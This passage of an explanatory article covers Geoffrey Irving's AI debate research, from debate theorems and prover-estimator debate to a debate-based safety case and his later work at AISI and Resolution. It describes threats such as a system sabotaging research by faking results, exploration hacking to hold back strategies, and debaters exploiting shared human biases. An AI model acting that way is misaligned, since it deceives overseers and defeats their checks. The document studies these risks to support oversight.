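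Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise their result as needing a constant number of human judgements, which means that the number doesn't grow with T. It can still be enormous. Their protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up, and has the judge collect r judgements on the disputed step, where

r = 192 × d² × ln 100.

If K is 1, then d is 150 and r is about 20 million. The protocol also requires Alice's probability to be within 1/(4d) of the raters' answers, which is 1/600 here. In the caffeine example, she would win if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of 20 million raters saw a flaw in that one study.

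Doing the entire task with real people would take at most T judgements, so with these constants, debate saves human effort only on tasks that would otherwise need more than about 20 million. The proof also requires the honest debater to estimate each probability from about 80 million simulated human judgements on a million-step task with K = 1. A practical system could ask a few raters and accept a less reliable verdict, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

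The number of judgements grows with K², reaching about 2 billion at K = 10. Even without the large constant, the savings disappear unless K is much smaller than the square root of T, which means well below 1,000 for a million-step task. In the worst case, K is roughly proportional to T, so the theorem helps only with tasks that are much less sensitive than that.

Irving and his colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. Its constants differ from those in the paper, so the figure of 20 million is specific to the protocol as printed. In the paper, they tell readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, explains that the Lean proof covers the correctness of the main protocol. The proof measures time only by counting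 oracle queries, leaves out memory use, and takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of having the debaters generate them together.

The computer check makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but it can't show that people or language models behave as the theorem assumes. When Irving announced the code to Lean users, he called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step", and said the work had been useful for learning the new version of Lean.

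### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. An AI system may instead rely on patterns it has absorbed from huge amounts of data, as in Irving's 2019 example of a feeling that it will rain. There may be no human-checkable version of that reasoning, or the only one may be far too long to write. Irving's June 2024 post with Brown-Cohen, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, gives an example in which the AI system needs t steps and the human version needs t¹⁰⁰. The human version is still polynomial, but nobody could produce it.

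An obvious remedy is to let Alice use her own shortcuts and break down only the steps that Bob disputes, but this brings back obfuscated arguments, since she can claim shortcuts that neither of them has. The 2024 post discusses letting Bob set a similar problem to which he secretly knows the answer, such as factoring a number he made by multiplying two primes. If a fresh copy of Alice gives a wrong answer, Bob has shown that she was bluffing. But for some kinds of problem, making up an example with a known answer is as hard as solving one. The three researchers later took a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

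The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the models, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

The theorem also allows for disagreement among people but not for mistakes they share. If three-quarters of raters see a flaw in a sound caffeine study, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. A debater could look for questions that people consistently get wrong and build a case on them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed this problem as future work in their conference slides, and Irving returned to it after he joined the UK government.

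### Two results from 2026

The 2023 paper counts how often the judge asks for a human judgement. A related question is how much of the debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that the problems debate can solve efficiently are exactly those for which the judge can read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. (The exact class is PSPACE with the addition of a short hint that depends only on the length of the input.)

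The proof uses cross-examination again, treating the judge's original procedure as a circuit with m logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about log₂ m bits for the gate's address and three more for its two inputs and its output, or log₂ m + 3 in total. The judge can't do much better, because any problem whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires reading at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three.

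The paper says the judge needs to read only around 20 bits of the debate for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is. This is too optimistic as a general rule, since the upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the square of the input length, the bound is about 43 bits. That is still tiny, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and includes no oracle for human judgement. The paper leaves open whether the saving holds with realistic debaters or real human values. Because the 20 bits measure how much the judge reads, they can't be compared directly with the 20 million judgements in the earlier protocol.

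Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, asked whether a second debater is necessary. They argue that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. The 2023 theorem holds even if the liar is far stronger than the honest debater, but it requires an honest debater that can carry out the task, and training has to produce one.

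A single prover can't replace debate for every task. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all computations that use a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, an efficient judge can't check enough of them. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for special cases in which a single prover is enough, and found two.

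One is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The prover uses cryptography to commit to a full list of questions and answers, and proves that the final result follows from them. The judge then checks a random sample of the answers. If a prover would have to falsify more than 1% of the judgements to change the result, its chance of passing 300 random checks would be less than 5%. In general, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of errors the computation can tolerate. The most efficient version protects only against provers with feasible computing power. Another version also works against unlimited provers, but requires more communication and more of the judge's time.

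In the other case, the black box follows a simple algebraic formula, a low-degree polynomial. A single query can then be enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a random point will probably expose a false one. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same with human judgement, which is why Irving insisted on relativisation.

The robust case is therefore more promising for human oversight. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered errors in the judgements. It doesn't help when a single clause makes a long contract unacceptable, because a random sample will probably miss it. In a debate with cross-examination, Bob can point to that clause.

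## What happened to the debate work after Irving joined the UK government?

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and informs policy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, announced the appointment on 5 February 2024 in the institute's *third progress report*. Irving started in April and later became chief scientist. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

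Irving gave two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI. Every technical approach still had important milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. He also thought too few people, especially senior researchers, were doing the technical work that helps governments and companies coordinate.

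The move was also a personal relief for Irving, because safety work inside AI companies speeds up AI too. He still thought the benefits outweighed this in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

Irving expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. Instead, he returned to debate through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Most of his early work at AISI was on safety cases for loss of control over AI.

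### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving wrote with Buhl, Pfau and one other colleague, sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate. In its scenario, a company uses a slightly superhuman system for AI research, and the danger is that the system sabotages the work, for example by faking results.

One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Debate training continues throughout, on questions such as whether an action was the right next step. The company also holds several debates about the finished paper and uses it only if it passes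 them all.

Debate training could at best limit how often the system errs, so the setting has to be low-stakes, meaning a few bad decisions can't do serious harm. The safety case then depends on four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that efficient, strong players exist; signs that training has levelled off | A way to show that the system isn't holding back |
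| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | A proof about the rules of the debate; trials with human judges | Evidence that arguments survive small errors and that human judgements are good enough |
| The system stays accurate in use | Continued training | A method for high-stakes settings, where one error could be disastrous |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Limits on what the system can do and regular resets | Support for systems that are far beyond human ability |

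A model might hold back by avoiding a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is known as exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One possible test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking, and called this a major gap. They thought exploration hacking was the main obstacle to successful training, but said this was "mostly a hunch".

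The argument that good play in debate leads to correct answers relies on comparing debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each path. This procedure would be impossible to run in practice, but if it is reliable and debate gives the same answers, then debate is reliable too.

The full procedure might not be reliable, though. Some truths rest on experience or research taste and are hard to defend step by step. A debater might also define a term differently in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can prevent this, but the new form of debate that Buhl and colleagues had in mind didn't include it. They expected getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts, and didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way.

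### Errors that people share

Six days after the sketch appeared, Irving addressed errors in human judgement in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Biases that people share don't cancel out over many judgements the way random mistakes tend to.

He proposed assuming that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob can then choose any questions, up to that fraction, and change the human answers however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives whatever Bob changes. An argument that depends on one human judgement would probably fail, but one with many separate supports might survive.

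Irving pointed out a serious difficulty with measuring ε. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that all fall in the other 1%.

Bob's list of answers to replace would also be too long to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it afresh about each question. The judge could test Cliff on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid this.

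A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known right answers. One suggestion in reply was to have teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little, but that would base a safety limit on usefulness instead of safety. The commenter also worried that any one question might depend on very few human answers, in which case Bob could replace them all.

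Later evidence suggests that human judges may be less reliable than they had seemed in some experiments. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### How prover-estimator debate works

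In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a form of debate meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. Earlier versions required one debater to find the flaw in the other's argument. In this version, the estimator only has to say how likely each part of the prover's argument is to be true, and the prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

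The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined the paper as authors. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from his probability matches her answer.
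2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subclaims. He can therefore say that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the original question. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
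5. Alice chooses a subclaim to dispute, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, human judgement settles it, and the debaters' last bet depends on that answer.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so Bob can't profit by lying early and switching to the truth later.

As in the RSA-2048 debate, the paper's example is a number x that both debaters know isn't prime but neither can factor. Alice claims x is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals and says none of the intervals contains a factor. Under the old rules, Bob has to pick an interval that does contain one, so she usually gets away with the lie.

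Suppose exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor of x. Under the new rules, Bob says that x is not prime and that each interval has a 10% chance of containing the factor. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice can't catch him in a contradiction. She could bet that one interval's chance of containing no factor is higher than Bob's 90%. If a judge settled the bet immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. Dividing the interval further doesn't help because she still doesn't know where the factor is, so she can no longer win the debate over a flaw that nobody can find.

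### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts have only a small effect on its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a δ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × δ chance of changing, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors.

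For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could make the proof certain to fail.

For a debate with d levels of subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things:

- **Completeness:** if the assumptions hold for a question, an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
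- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can limit her average payoff to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power.

Alice therefore does best by being right. The guarantee applies if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to the strategy that works best for her given Bob's best response.

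An honest Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true answer, but Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument. This makes the method safer but less useful.

The numbers are far from practical. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only about a four-millionth of the final stake. Guaranteeing that she is right on 95% of questions requires both assumptions to hold on all but about two questions in a billion. In the same case, the paper's bound on Bob's computing, measured in uses of Alice's abilities, exceeds 10¹⁹. A trained Bob might need much less, but the claim that his effort is comparable to Alice's is about how it grows with the size of the problem, so the two could still need very different amounts of computing in practice.

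The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers at every step, which could take exponential time to find.

### Objections to the new protocol

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter explanation, drew several objections. Barnes, whose experiments had uncovered obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty is staying safe without also rejecting long, delicate honest arguments. She didn't think the new protocol solved her original examples.

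This is a strong objection. In one of those examples, the honest debater proves that a primality test is reliable, and each step of the proof must be correct. Prover-estimator debate can stop a false argument about factors from winning, but it may also reject the honest proof. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He wanted more experiments with people and better sets of test questions, since later studies had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

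Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have similar abilities, as two copies of one model would. Bob should also have access to Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is much stronger or a very different kind of model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of human bias. If people tend to disbelieve claims that sound negative, Alice can word her subclaims to exploit this. Bob then has to either disagree with the judge or contradict himself. Irving called this "a big issue" and pointed to his post on systematic errors. He was particularly concerned about using AI for safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

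It's also unclear how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that they exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a judge has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten studies based on the same faulty data should count as one. Irving returned to this problem in a 2026 paper with Bowkis and others, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which warns that AI safety researchers could make systematic errors that nobody detects. A related post with the same title says that debate may not work, partly because there is no good way to combine correlated evidence.

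### An attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran the first full training experiment with prover-estimator debate. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and asked them questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the human judge.

Training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover hardly changed. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims drifted from the original claim and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

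Guan and Hou didn't think this refuted the theory, but they concluded that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. They regarded the failure as structural, not just a result of using small models. Their experiment can't establish this, because the debates were shallow, the largest model completed only 120 rounds of training in four days, and they trained the estimator to match the judge's answers instead of training it on the game's own rewards. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so it's still unknown whether the method can handle those in practice.

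### The Alignment Project and Resolution

AISI also supported outside research through the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme it launched in August 2025 and its alignment team ran. The proposed research topics included problems about human judges, which AISI based on Irving and Askell's 2019 call for social scientists.

In May 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, but would stay on as an adviser. When he left DeepMind, he had believed that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged in AI companies, which had the best models and the most computing power. "This was a bad take!" he now wrote. Some research does need that access, but he thought people in companies too easily came to see such research as the only important kind.

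By August he was telling 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. The companies already had many such researchers, so one more would add less there than elsewhere. But he thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

In June 2026, Irving and colleagues launched Sequent, a nonprofit formed by researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, an organisation that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They soon renamed it Resolution because, Irving explained, a friend and former colleague had recently started a company called Sequent. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs.

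Besides scalable oversight, Resolution's approaches include learning theory, the study of the personas that models adopt, and the theory of rational agents. Its founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, but hope that progress in one can fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach. The founders call debate "useless" if training can't reach its safe equilibria, which is the concern that Guan and Hou's experiment raised.

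They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that Resolution should publish obstacles and signs of progress all the time, and not wait until the end to raise the alarm.

In the same August interview, a month after the corrected theorem appeared, Irving said that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He thought the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, and said he hadn't fully understood it until a couple of years earlier. Since models could still manage only a couple of turns of debate, he concluded that current experiments can't show how superhuman debaters would behave, and that theory is needed to study problems that haven't appeared yet.

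Irving said that AI development should slow down now, and that the best time to do so was probably in the past. He expected superintelligence within two or three years, but accepted that it could take ten. More time might let companies use safer training methods, even if those methods were two to ten times slower. He thought agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could be enough to bring about a slowdown. A company that slowed down alone might bring the others closer to agreeing, but he recognised that this would be hard.

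Irving acknowledged that slowing down would delay stronger, more useful models, and that the restrictions wouldn't affect every company equally. Even so, he thought it was worth doing, since people were still learning to use the models they already had and could keep benefiting from them for years.
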